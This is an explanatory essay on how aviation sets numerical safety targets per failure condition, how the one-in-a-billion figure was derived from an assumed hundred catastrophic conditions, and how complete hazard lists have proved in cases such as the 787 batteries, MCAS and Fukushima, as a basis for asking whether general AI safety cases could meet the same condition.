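# Whether numerical safety targets need a complete list of failures, and whether general AI can meet that condition

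## How aviation lists failure conditions and sets a target for each

A probabilistic safety target is the highest probability of some kind of harm that a regulator will allow per flight hour, year of operation or other unit of exposure. The best-known example is in civil aviation, where a failure in an airliner's systems that would kill several people must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or lower. Manufacturers have to show this before a new type of airliner goes into service. This raises the question of whether other technologies, including artificial intelligence, could work to similar targets.

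The argument that general AI failures cannot be completely listed starts from how aviation sets targets. Aviation sets each target for a failure condition, roughly a specific bad state of the aircraft, so engineers must list the failure conditions and grade them by severity before they can set any targets. It may be impossible to make such a list for a general AI system, meaning an AI model with its tools and interfaces that people can use for an open range of tasks its makers did not specify. If so, its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting) would differ in kind from an aircraft's, and more engineering effort would not remove the difference.

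The first two steps are claims about aircraft, and the regulators' own documents go most of the way to settling them.

### Failures, failure conditions and risk

In the United States, the rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers the systems and equipment of large airplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised it in August 2024 with the final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The same week, the FAA issued *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to show compliance, though manufacturers may propose another.

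The circular defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a component, part or element from working as intended, whether it stops working entirely or works incorrectly. The FAA classes mistakes by pilots, mechanics or designers as errors, which can cause failures. A failure condition is a state of the whole system, caused by one or more failures or errors, and engineers describe it by its effect on people and on the aircraft. For example, a burst hydraulic line is a failure, while "the aircraft cannot slow down after landing, and the crew does not know it" is a failure condition that many different failures might cause.

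The circular uses the word "hazard" without defining it. Here it means a condition that can lead to harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguished hazard from risk, which takes that likelihood into account. Their example is the ocean, which is the same hazard to everybody but a large risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on the Queen Elizabeth.

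The two engineering consultants also gave the definition of risk that much of the field has used since. An analyst of risk, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the more common formula, probability times consequence. An accident that kills one person every ten years and an accident that kills a thousand every ten thousand years have the same product, a tenth of a death per year, but hardly anyone would call them the same risk. So they kept each scenario in its own row. Sorting the rows by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst row backwards produces a curve that shows, for any amount of damage, the chance of suffering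 at least that much. TU Delft's online textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* still presents the product first, then the set of scenarios as the more general idea.

Section 25.1309 fits this scheme closely. It sets a maximum probability p for each row, depending on the consequence x, but no maximum for the sum of the rows. In either version, the scenarios come first, because p and x describe a scenario s that somebody has already written down.

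### Five classes of severity

Aviation grades the severity of failure conditions on a five-level scale. The FAA assigns each level a probability term and defines each term as a range of average probability per flight hour.

| Severity class | Typical effects | Allowed probability | Range per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None |
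| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort in the cabin | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less, above 10⁻⁵ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, a less efficient crew, distress and possibly injuries in the cabin | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less, above 10⁻⁷ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less, above 10⁻⁹ |
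| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

A design can have a lower failure probability than its range and still comply, because only the upper end is a limit. Each limit is "about" a given value, and for the two strictest terms the FAA accepts a calculated probability of up to three times that value, so 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still pass as extremely improbable. Minor conditions require no calculation, since ordinary industry practice already meets their target.

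The averages run over the whole fleet. Take the number of times engineers predict that a condition will occur in the life of every airplane of the type, and divide by all the hours those airplanes will fly. Suppose a type flies 100 million hours in all. A condition at 10⁻⁵ would then turn up about a thousand times, one at 10⁻⁷ about ten times, and one at 10⁻⁹ would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of turning up even once. That agrees with the verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the condition to occur in the entire operational life of all airplanes of the type. (The billionth itself comes from a British assumption, made for Concorde, about how many catastrophic conditions an aircraft has.)

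### The functional hazard assessment

Engineers produce the list through a functional hazard assessment. They review every function of a system, list the failure conditions that would result if it were lost or went wrong, and classify each condition by severity. They do this before the detailed safety analysis, and often before they have settled the design, then update the assessment as the design develops.

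Aviation engineers begin by listing what the aircraft has to do. SAE, an engineering standards body, published a worked example based on the S18, a hypothetical twin-engine airliner with 300 to 350 seats. *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015), a joint report from Boeing and an Italian research institute, lists the S18's nine basic functions, which include structural integrity, control in the air, control on the ground, and power generation and distribution. Each function is divided into smaller ones. Control on the ground, for example, includes slowing the aircraft. The wheel brakes do this, and they also steer the aircraft by braking one side harder, stop the wheels from spinning once the gear retracts, and hold the aircraft still when it is parked.

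The engineers then ask how each function could go wrong. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis*, guidance for defence projects, lists prompts for this: the function may be absent, degraded, incorrect, unrequested, too early, too late, or performed wrongly by a person. Under this guidance, analysts also consider what harm a function might do when it works as intended.

Functions also have to be examined together. The aircraft may be lost if failure conditions in two systems occur at once, even if each is only minor or major by itself, so the FAA wants each function checked against the others in its own system and against related functions elsewhere on the aircraft. Some equipment also has to be examined separately, because a pressure bottle or a battery can hurt people without any function failing.

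Engineers next consider the flight phase and the surrounding conditions. Bad weather or a long distance to the nearest airport can make a failure worse. A second system that does the same job can reduce the effects, as can a crew that notices the trouble and has time to act. Engineers need to combine only the factors they expect to occur together, which limits the number of cases.

Once the situation is fixed, the team judges the effects on the aircraft, on the flight crew, on the passengers and cabin crew, and on anyone else at risk, such as mechanics and ground handlers. The effects determine the severity class, and the table gives the allowed probability for that class, so nobody debates the number separately.

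### Slowing down on the ground, row by row

The function "decelerate the aircraft on the ground" is a good example because several published documents analyse parts of it. The first four rows below come from the UK Ministry of Defence, which adapted them from an SAE standard. The fifth reflects an FAA exception. The last two come from the S18 brake requirements that Bozzano and colleagues reproduced. Those requirements give only a probability term, so the severity class in these two rows is inferred from that term.

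| Failure condition | Phase | Effect | Severity class | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of deceleration, crew not warned | Landing or rejected takeoff | High-speed overrun of the runway | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
| Loss of deceleration, crew not warned | Taxi | Low-speed contact with a terminal, aircraft or vehicle | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
| Loss of deceleration, crew warned | Landing | Crew picks a more suitable airport, alerts emergency services and prepares the cabin for an overrun | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
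| Loss of deceleration, crew warned | Taxi | Crew steers clear of obstacles | No safety effect | None |
| Reduced braking after a single brake failure | Landing or rejected takeoff | Longer stopping distance | Not graded | None; a design limit applies |
| All wheels brake uncommanded and lock | Takeoff roll, before V1 | Takeoff fails with room left to stop | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| All wheels brake uncommanded | Takeoff roll, after V1 | Takeoff fails with too little runway left | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |

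One loss of function gives four rows with four different classes. The same dead brakes are catastrophic at landing speed and harmless at walking pace if the pilots know about them. On landing, the warning alone moves the condition down one class, and the ceiling loosens by a factor of a hundred. (The ministry's own table has the word "unannunciated", meaning that the crew gets no warning, against all four of its rows. In the last two the crew plainly acts on a warning, so the label there looks like a slip.)

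The ministry names reduced braking as a further failure condition but does not analyze it. The FAA excludes single brake failures from the probability scheme because a brake can fail in such diverse circumstances that any structured attempt to determine the outcome or the frequency gives an "indeterminate" result. Another regulation already requires that no such failure more than double the braked stopping distance. So even for a function as well understood as braking, the regulator identified a failure that it could not grade, and it used a design rule instead of a probability target.

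The S18 requirements limit uncommanded braking during takeoff to about 10⁻⁷ below V1 and 10⁻⁹ above it. V1 is the speed beyond which the crew can no longer abandon the takeoff and stop on the remaining runway. The limit is also 10⁻⁹ for a single wheel that brakes slightly during takeoff, undetected and without locking, although this sounds much milder. Bozzano and colleagues do not give the reason, but it is probably heat, since a dragging brake gets very hot and the wheel then retracts into the aircraft.

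The target also depends on the level of the function. In the S18 requirements, loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected takeoff, with or without a warning, has a ceiling of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times higher than the ceiling in the first row of the table. This is presumably because spoilers and reverse thrust can still slow an aircraft without wheel brakes, while the first row covers the loss of every means of slowing it.

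Severity is a judgment, and people in the industry dispute it. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has published a paper on how to grade runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway after its brakes or steering fail. The outcome depends largely on what lies beside the runway, such as obstacles or ground too soft to support the aircraft. Manufacturers complained that one of the grading approaches under consideration was excessive and could force unnecessary design changes, given how few excursions had been traced to system failures. The grade matters to them because moving a failure from hazardous to catastrophic lowers its allowed probability by a factor of a hundred.

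### From a row to a calculated probability

For most hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions, the manufacturer must then show, usually with some calculation, that the design stays below the maximum allowed probability. Manufacturers often use a fault tree, a diagram with the failure condition at the top and the combinations of failures that could cause it below.

In an FAA example, a flight lasts 2.5 hours. One part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the chance that it fails during the flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. A second part, whose failure can go unnoticed, fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and is checked every ten hours, so the chance that it has already failed is about 10⁻⁵. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is the product, 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. The example has seven such combinations, which total roughly 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, just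 under the limit for catastrophic failure conditions. The design would still have to change, because three of the seven break separate limits on hidden failures.

The analysis can also include the probabilities of outside conditions, and the FAA has accepted figures for some of them. For example, crews reject takeoff on about 1.5 in every 10,000 flights, and at high energy, close to V1, on about 7 in every million. The analysis leaves out the probability of crew mistakes because the FAA considers it infeasible to estimate. Instead, the analysis assumes that pilots respond correctly if the warning is recognizable and the workload is manageable. The third row of the braking table depends on this assumption.

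The most important point for the argument about AI is that each fault tree starts from a condition already on the list. The FAA expects a detailed analysis for each hazardous or catastrophic condition "identified by" the functional hazard assessment. If nobody wrote a condition down, it has no severity class, and so no ceiling and no fault tree, and the manufacturer's figures are the same as if the condition could not happen. The targets for aircraft therefore depend on the list, as the second step of the argument claims.

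### Why the list can be finite

No one could list every way the parts of an airliner might fail. The FAA acknowledges this for equipment built from modern microcircuits, where it considers an exhaustive part-by-part analysis impractical. When engineers analyze the equipment by function instead, the FAA suggests that they compensate for the lost detail with conservative assumptions, such as that every failure of the unit causes the failure condition in question.

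Engineers avoid the problem by deriving the list of failure conditions from functions. Each function can fail in only a few ways that matter to the people on board, however many causes each failure has. Deceleration can fail in three ways (loss, reduction, uncommanded braking), during four phases (taxi, takeoff, landing, rejected takeoff), with or without a warning to the crew. That makes 24 cells, many of them empty or harmless. If a computer with ten times as many transistors controlled the brakes, there would be more possible causes of failure, but the cells would stay the same unless the computer also performed a new function.

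The circular gives the example of a predictive windshear system, which warns pilots of sudden changes in the wind ahead. Its software and interfaces might count as complex, and nobody could list all its internal states, but the FAA reduces its potential failures to three: false alerts, misleading information, and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

"Misleading information" covers a great many different wrong messages. Kaplan and Garrick noted that their scenarios are also categories. "Pipe break," for example, covers breaks of every kind and size, each with slightly different damage. Grouping works as long as the members of a category do about the same amount of harm. When they do not, the analyst has to split the row, as the braking table splits loss of deceleration by phase and by warning. The windshear device needs only three rows because it does one thing, for one crew, in one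 kind of situation, and the worst effect of a wrong message is fairly clear.

Listing failure conditions is also easier because engineers specify what each aircraft system, such as the brakes, is for before they build it. Gaps in that description lead to gaps in the list. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that hazard identification may be incomplete if the description leaves out subsidiary or non-obvious functions. It tells analysts to look specifically for these, including functions that protect against hazards or moderate the failure of other functions.

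Strictly speaking, nobody knows that the list of failure conditions is complete. The FAA writes that a functional hazard assessment "requires experienced engineering judgment to ensure completeness", along with early discussion between the manufacturer and the regulator. It calls the work of identifying and classifying failure conditions "necessarily qualitative", while the later assessment of probabilities may be qualitative or quantitative. Engineers can draw on the service records of similar aircraft, study each zone of the airframe for equipment that might damage its neighbours, and trace the effects of outside events such as bird strikes and burst tires. The agency notes that such studies might turn up failures that nobody would otherwise have foreseen. Even with these methods, the claim that the list is complete rests only on engineers' judgment, although the one-in-a-billion figure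 at the end of the process is derived.

### Reactors and medical devices

Other industries also begin by identifying what could go wrong. The safety of a nuclear reactor rests partly on a probabilistic risk assessment, which lists accident scenarios, estimates the frequency and consequence of each, and adds them up to calculate total risk. Makers of medical devices follow an international standard, ISO 14971, under which they write down the device's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and identify the hazards that could arise. Only then do they estimate the risk of each hazardous situation and decide whether it is acceptable. The two industries use different units of exposure and different amounts of arithmetic, but both must identify scenarios before they can put numbers on the risk.

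Reactor analysts were also early to hear the objection that no list of failures can be complete. Kaplan and Garrick, whose main example was the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment from the 1970s, paraphrased one of the study's critics. The critic argued that the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so no amount of care could make the results trustworthy, because there would always be scenarios "you haven't thought of". Kaplan and Garrick accepted this as a valid point about risk analysis but not as a reason to avoid building reactors, since whatever a country did instead would need its own risk analysis, which would also be incomplete.

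## How the one-in-a-billion target depends on the number of failure conditions

In the 1960s, Britain set a limit on the combined probability of all the catastrophic failure conditions on Concorde. To check that limit, engineers would have had to analyse every condition and add up the probabilities. Aviation regulators instead assumed a number of conditions and divided the limit by it, which gave the one-in-a-billion target for each condition.

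### Where the billionth comes from

Early airliners had no numerical targets. Designers assumed that any single part might fail and made sure that the aircraft would survive the failure. Later aircraft needed more and more systems to fly safely, and regulators wanted assurance that this would not increase the number of accidents.

According to an appendix to the FAA's circular, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly 10 percent of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and concluded that Concorde's systems should cause less than one severe accident in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The Concorde standard applied this limit to all catastrophic failure conditions together and set no separate limit for each one.

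Working out that total proved "onerous and somewhat impractical", in the FAA's words. So the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA took over the British approach in 1982 and has not changed the numbers since.

The accident rate and the 10 percent are rough estimates of what had happened, but the FAA's account gives no source for the figure of 100 failure conditions. The training company Sassofia (2024) explains in its notes on the European version of the rule that this number was assumed "arbitrarily", because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the 10⁻⁷ limit until someone has analysed all its systems together.

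### Other aircraft, other counts

The target for one condition is A × f ÷ N, where A is the accident rate, f is the share of accidents that systems cause, and N is the assumed number of catastrophic conditions. Regulators have since repeated the calculation with other values.

The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), guidance for small aircraft, starts from about one fatal accident per ten thousand flight hours, the historical rate for light single-engine airplanes in poor visibility. It attributes 10 percent of these accidents to systems, or 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. It then assumes about ten potentially catastrophic conditions, this time based on past service, so the target for each is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. This is a thousand times looser than for an airliner, with a factor of a hundred due to the higher accident rate and a factor of ten due only to the shorter list of conditions.

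Under the same guidance, an aircraft with "considerably more than 10" catastrophic conditions may need stricter targets. EASA's *Equipment, systems, and installations* (2015), a set of conditions for certain drones, also allows 10⁻⁶ on the assumption of about ten catastrophic conditions. A manufacturer whose drone does not fit that assumption has to reach an early agreement with the agency. Under the UK government's *Design Safety Targets*, a regulation for military aircraft, the usual figure of a hundred conditions may be too many for a simple drone and too few for a complex aircraft, so the military regulator has to validate the number before agreeing to a target.

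According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA has also kept the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures in the "Enhanced" category of vertical take-off aircraft. The target gives the intended total probability only if an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically. Passengers may reasonably expect an air taxi to be as safe as an airliner, but that expectation is not evidence that an air taxi has about that many.

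### The sum and the part that the targets do not limit

Suppose the list for an aircraft contains N catastrophic failure conditions, with probabilities p₁ to p_N per flight hour. Let O be the omitted risk, which here means the combined probability of all the catastrophic conditions that are not on the list. The total is

T = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N + O

(Two conditions can occur on the same flight, so T may overstate the chance of a catastrophe, but it cannot understate it.)

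If every listed condition meets a target t, the listed part of the sum is at most N × t. For a hundred conditions at 10⁻⁹ each, this limit is 10⁻⁷, as the British regulators intended. But meeting the targets does not limit O, the unlisted part, because each calculation starts from a listed condition. The total therefore stays within 10⁻⁷ only if the list has no more than about a hundred catastrophic conditions, omits nothing that matters, and gives each condition the right severity class.

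The table below shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails. In every case the manufacturer has met every target on paper, and each listed condition is as likely as its target allows.

| Case | Total per flight hour | Multiple of the 10⁻⁷ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 conditions at 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| 100 conditions at 3 × 10⁻⁹, the most the FAA normally accepts | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 |
| 1,000 conditions at 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10 |
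| 100 conditions at 10⁻⁹, and one omitted condition at 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 |
| 99 conditions at 10⁻⁹, and one wrongly classed as hazardous, at 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| 99 conditions at 10⁻⁹, and one wrongly classed as major, at 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 101 |

With a thousand conditions, systems alone could cause as many severe accidents as the British regulators had attributed to all causes together. This error is the easiest to catch, because anyone with the finished list can count the conditions. But manufacturers do not always have to add the figures back up. The UK government calls target-setting a "one-way process", from the whole aircraft down to each system, and does not require the reverse calculation for military aircraft based on certified civil designs. Many conditions are probably far less likely than their targets allow, so a thousand conditions need not mean ten times as many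 accidents, but the targets no longer guarantee the intended limit.

An omitted condition is harder to catch, since it appears in none of the calculations. In a fleet that flies 100 million hours, the hundred listed conditions would cause at most about ten catastrophes, while a single omitted condition at 10⁻⁶ per hour would cause about a hundred. If engineers made all hundred listed conditions ten times less likely, the total would fall only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or by about 8 percent.

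The largest error in the table comes from putting a listed condition in the wrong severity class. If engineers class a catastrophic condition as major, it is allowed a probability of about 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times too high and a hundred times the 10⁻⁷ limit for all catastrophic conditions together. Engineers would also examine it less closely. The FAA often accepts a major condition without any calculation, for example when the system closely resembles one with a good service record. Its ban on catastrophes from a single failure also does not cover conditions classed as major. Classing a catastrophic condition as hazardous is a smaller mistake, but it lets that one condition use up the whole 10⁻⁷.

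### What counts as one condition

A target for each condition also needs a rule about what counts as one condition. If engineers split a catastrophic condition into ten narrower ones, each is allowed a probability of 10⁻⁹, so the same events could together reach 10⁻⁸ for the same aircraft. Merging conditions has the opposite effect. If engineers listed only "loss of the aircraft through a system failure", a single 10⁻⁹ target would cover everything, and the limit on total risk would be a hundred times stricter than the British regulators intended.

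The FAA's definitions prevent the crudest way of splitting one failure condition into several. Failures with the same effect belong to the same failure condition and the same fault tree, so a manufacturer cannot treat "the wheels lock because of a computer fault" and "the wheels lock because of a stuck valve" as two conditions, each with its own one-in-a-billion allowance.

Other splits are legitimate and often necessary, such as separating uncommanded braking before V1 from uncommanded braking after it. An engineer could also separate wet runways from dry ones, or long runways from short ones, and give reasons for each split. The UK government advises choosing conditions at "the appropriate level" for efficient system design, which is sensible but does not determine how many conditions to list.

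Combinations make the count of catastrophic conditions even less definite. Two conditions that are each minor or major may be catastrophic together, and a thousand such conditions form 499,500 pairs. Nobody could examine every pair in detail, so engineers look for the ones that matter, and the count depends partly on how many they find.

The unit of exposure could weaken a target in a similar way, but the FAA has a rule to prevent this. For example, a condition that can occur only during landing might have a probability of 10⁻⁸ per landing on an aircraft whose flights last ten hours. Averaged over the flight, its probability would be 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. The FAA instead has engineers divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is, so the figure remains 10⁻⁸ and the condition misses the target.

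### What the FAA claims for its numbers

According to the appendix, the FAA's probability values, including the one-in-a-billion figure, are only for evaluating "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. They do not represent the agency's goals or expectations for accident rates, and the FAA does not present the one-in-a-billion figure as a measure of how safe an aircraft is.

The FAA does not define "statistically controllable", but the British military regulation gives some idea of what the term excludes. Engineers can estimate how often a valve or sensor will fail from the record of similar parts. The UK government considers that they cannot predict probabilities this way for software, lightning strikes or structural failure, and relies on design standards for those.

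Even the listed part of the sum is less certain than it looks. The probability of a listed condition is p = r + d, where r comes from failures with a measurable rate and d comes from everything else, such as software faults, design mistakes and crew errors. Manufacturers calculate r and try to keep d small through disciplined development, testing and review. When a manufacturer reports 10⁻⁹ for a condition, that figure covers only r, and d could be larger without anyone knowing.

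The estimate of r is also imprecise. The FAA says that data on component failures are usually not good enough for accurate probabilities, which is why it writes "on the order of" before each figure and wants manufacturers to allow for the uncertainty conservatively. A calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a condition is extremely improbable, and even a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

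The FAA keeps the Concorde numbers because airliners built under the whole approach, which combines the calculations with fail-safe design and engineering judgment, have proved acceptably safe in service. This service record is better evidence than the original division by a hundred, because it includes accidents whether or not anyone had listed their causes. But it reflects the approach as a whole, so it cannot show that a hundred was the right number or that any particular list was complete. A new kind of system has no such record when its makers first have to argue that it is safe.

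### What this means for the argument about AI

The Concorde standard limited the total probability that an aircraft's systems would cause a catastrophe, but regulators found that limit impractical to check, and the FAA's present targets do not guarantee a limit on the total. An aircraft's safety case therefore does not prove that its systems will cause a catastrophe less than once in ten million flight hours. If an AI developer cannot calculate the total probability of a catastrophe, that alone does not put its safety case in a different class from an aircraft's.

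The part of the argument that still holds is that aircraft manufacturers need the list of failure conditions, and they need it for more than setting targets. Engineers decide how rigorously to develop and check a piece of software based on how severe the effects of its failure could be. They also need to know which conditions are catastrophic before they can show that no single failure causes one. An AI developer without a usable list could not do either of these things in the way that aviation does, even if nobody asked for a figure for total risk.

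## How complete hazard lists have proved for bounded systems

Investigators and researchers have checked how complete lists of failure conditions are in practice. The fairest test is on the systems the method was made for, such as airliners, reactors and chemical plants, whose functions engineers specify in advance. If engineers miss important failures even in these systems, an AI system without a usable list differs less from an aircraft than it would if the aircraft's list were complete.

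A hazard list can be wrong in three ways. It can omit a condition, put one in too mild a severity class, or rely on a calculated probability that is far too low. Only the first error makes the list incomplete, but the other two can be just as deadly.

### The Boeing 787 batteries: wrong probability

In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787s within nine days. The first was on a Japan Airlines aircraft parked in Boston, where a mechanic found smoke and flames coming from the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. The second was on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, which made an emergency landing. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded US-registered 787s.

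The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined the Boston fire and Boeing's safety assessment in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). According to the report, Boeing had listed both relevant conditions. It classed a battery venting smoke with fire as catastrophic, and venting or smoke without fire as hazardous. Neither severity rating looks too mild in hindsight.

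Boeing badly underestimated the probability that a battery cell would vent, predicting about one event in 10 million flight hours. Cells vented in both incidents, and by then the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, about 0.005 events would be expected in that time, and the chance of two or more would be about one in 74,000. The observed rate was nearly 400 times the prediction, although two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

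GS Yuasa, which made the batteries, based the prediction on a statistical estimate from about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. The NTSB accepted this as normal practice for parts that work under similar conditions. But it found no documented comparison of conditions in industrial use with those on an aircraft, where altitude changes, for example, put extra stress on the cells.

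Boeing also missed a way for the battery to catch fire. Its engineers believed that only overcharging could cause a fire, so they designed protections to make overcharging extremely improbable. They knew a cell could short-circuit internally, but they assumed it would vent without catching fire or setting off neighbouring cells.

That assumption rested largely on one test from November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell in a preproduction battery. The cell smoked, and the cells next to it warmed up but did not vent. Unlike a battery installed on the aircraft, the test battery was not electrically grounded, and it was tested at the mild temperature of the equipment bay rather than at its maximum of 70°C. After the Boston fire, the NTSB and a testing company repeated the test at the maximum temperature, and the overheating spread to every cell. Japanese investigators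 ran three more tests. The overheating spread in the two tests with a grounded battery and stayed in one cell in the third.

So Boeing's list of failure conditions was adequate here, but its list of causes was incomplete, and reviewers at Boeing and the FAA did not notice the gap. Boeing's redesign included better insulation between the cells and a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. The enclosure is meant to protect the aircraft even if the battery fails for a reason nobody has thought of. Engineers could design for that only because "battery fire" was on the list of failure conditions.

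### MCAS on the 737 MAX: wrong severity

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor measured such an angle. False sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly soon after takeoff on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and all 346 people on board died.

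Boeing had also listed this condition. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's functional hazard assessment included "uncommanded MCAS" in normal flight, up to the maximum distance MCAS could move the stabilizer, and Boeing classed it as major. The FAA prohibits designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, but this rule didn't apply to a major condition, so Boeing could let one faulty sensor trigger MCAS.

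The severity class depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would readily notice the stabilizer moving, correct it without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabilizer if it kept moving. Boeing checked these assumptions with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would.

On the accident flights, the false sensor reading moved the stabilizer, but it also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had not simulated any of these warnings, and the crews did not respond as it had assumed. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the automatic trim and landed safely. The same failure could therefore be survivable or fatal, depending on how quickly the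 crew understood it.

Aviation keeps its hazard lists short by grouping failures by their effect, but a single entry can then cover cases of very different severity. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator test looked at how pilots responded to uncommanded MCAS activation, regardless of the cause. The cause mattered, because a bad sensor also set off alarms that made the pilots' job harder, and Boeing had tested only a mild case.

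The FAA also commissioned an outside review, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traced one of Boeing's assumptions to FAA guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to recognize a malfunction and three seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. The reviewers found no studies supporting these times. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer ones, even for events the pilots expected.

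The reviewers also questioned a probability used in the safety assessment. For an MCAS condition that Boeing had classed as hazardous, the assessment reached the required 10⁻⁷ partly by multiplying by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope. With that factor, the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target. The JATR considered the 10⁻³ figure to be meant for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation.

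The FAA could not easily have caught any of this, because it received only a summary of the functional hazard assessment. The summary left out important assumptions and came too late to influence the design of MCAS. The description of MCAS was also scattered across several documents.

### The Fukushima tsunami: a missing hazard

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff later reviewed the accident for lessons about probabilistic risk assessment. In *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (2016), Siu, Compton and colleagues wrote that risk analysts had generally discounted external floods before the accident, and that many had concentrated on failures that start inside the plant. Their review covers general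 practice in the field, not the plant operator's own calculations, so it shows how analysts could overlook such a hazard but does not establish exactly what the operator left out.

Reactor analysts usually screen hazards before building a detailed model and drop those they consider too unlikely or too mild to matter. The dropped hazards add nothing to the calculated risk.

This omission was hardly a failure of imagination, because analysts had recognized the importance of external hazards since the early days of risk assessment. Floods had affected nuclear plants at Blayais in France in 1999 and at Madras in India in 2004. Siu and colleagues warn against dismissing lessons from plants in other countries or with other designs.

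Analysts also lacked good methods for accidents that involve several reactors at once. At Fukushima, workers first got a mobile power supply connected to a Unit 2 system and working the day after the plant lost power. Minutes later, a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the equipment. An analysis of Unit 2 alone would not have included this scenario.

Adding "very large tsunami" to the list would still leave out smaller floods that get past the defences. At Onagawa, another Japanese plant, the tsunami did not rise above the level of the site, but water got past a barrier and caused significant flooding. Inspections of flood defences ordered by the American regulator after Fukushima showed that floods well below the design level could be a significant risk if seals failed or water took a route that nobody had analysed.

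### Lists from separate teams

These three cases are well known because something went wrong, and good lists do not lead to accident reports. The cases therefore show that each kind of error can happen in a heavily regulated industry, but not how often lists fail or how good an ordinary list is. Experiments in which separate teams analyse the same system give a better idea of ordinary lists, because researchers do not choose the system for having failed.

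In one such experiment, two teams of mixed staff at two large teaching hospitals in England separately studied how their hospitals used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team goes through a process or design step by step, asks what could fail, and scores each possible failure. The teams divided the process into much the same steps. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

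Two companies competing for a British defence contract did better. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the companies' hazard lists for equipment to be fitted to a land vehicle or similar platform. Both companies had the same requirements, used experienced safety engineers and worked almost the same number of hours. They used checklists, past experience and a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team asks what would happen if each part of a design deviated from its intended behaviour. Independent auditors matched up the two lists halfway through the assessment phase, and different auditors did so again at the end.

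| System | Length of the two lists | Entries on both | Share of all entries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital antibiotics | 50 and 50 | 17 | 20% |
| Defence equipment, halfway | 45 and 33 | 22 | 39% |
| Defence equipment, at the end | 40 and 41 | 35 | 76% |

The defence lists became much more similar over time, which suggests that early lists in particular deserve little trust. Even at the end, each company had missed hazards that sound obvious. One omitted excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation.

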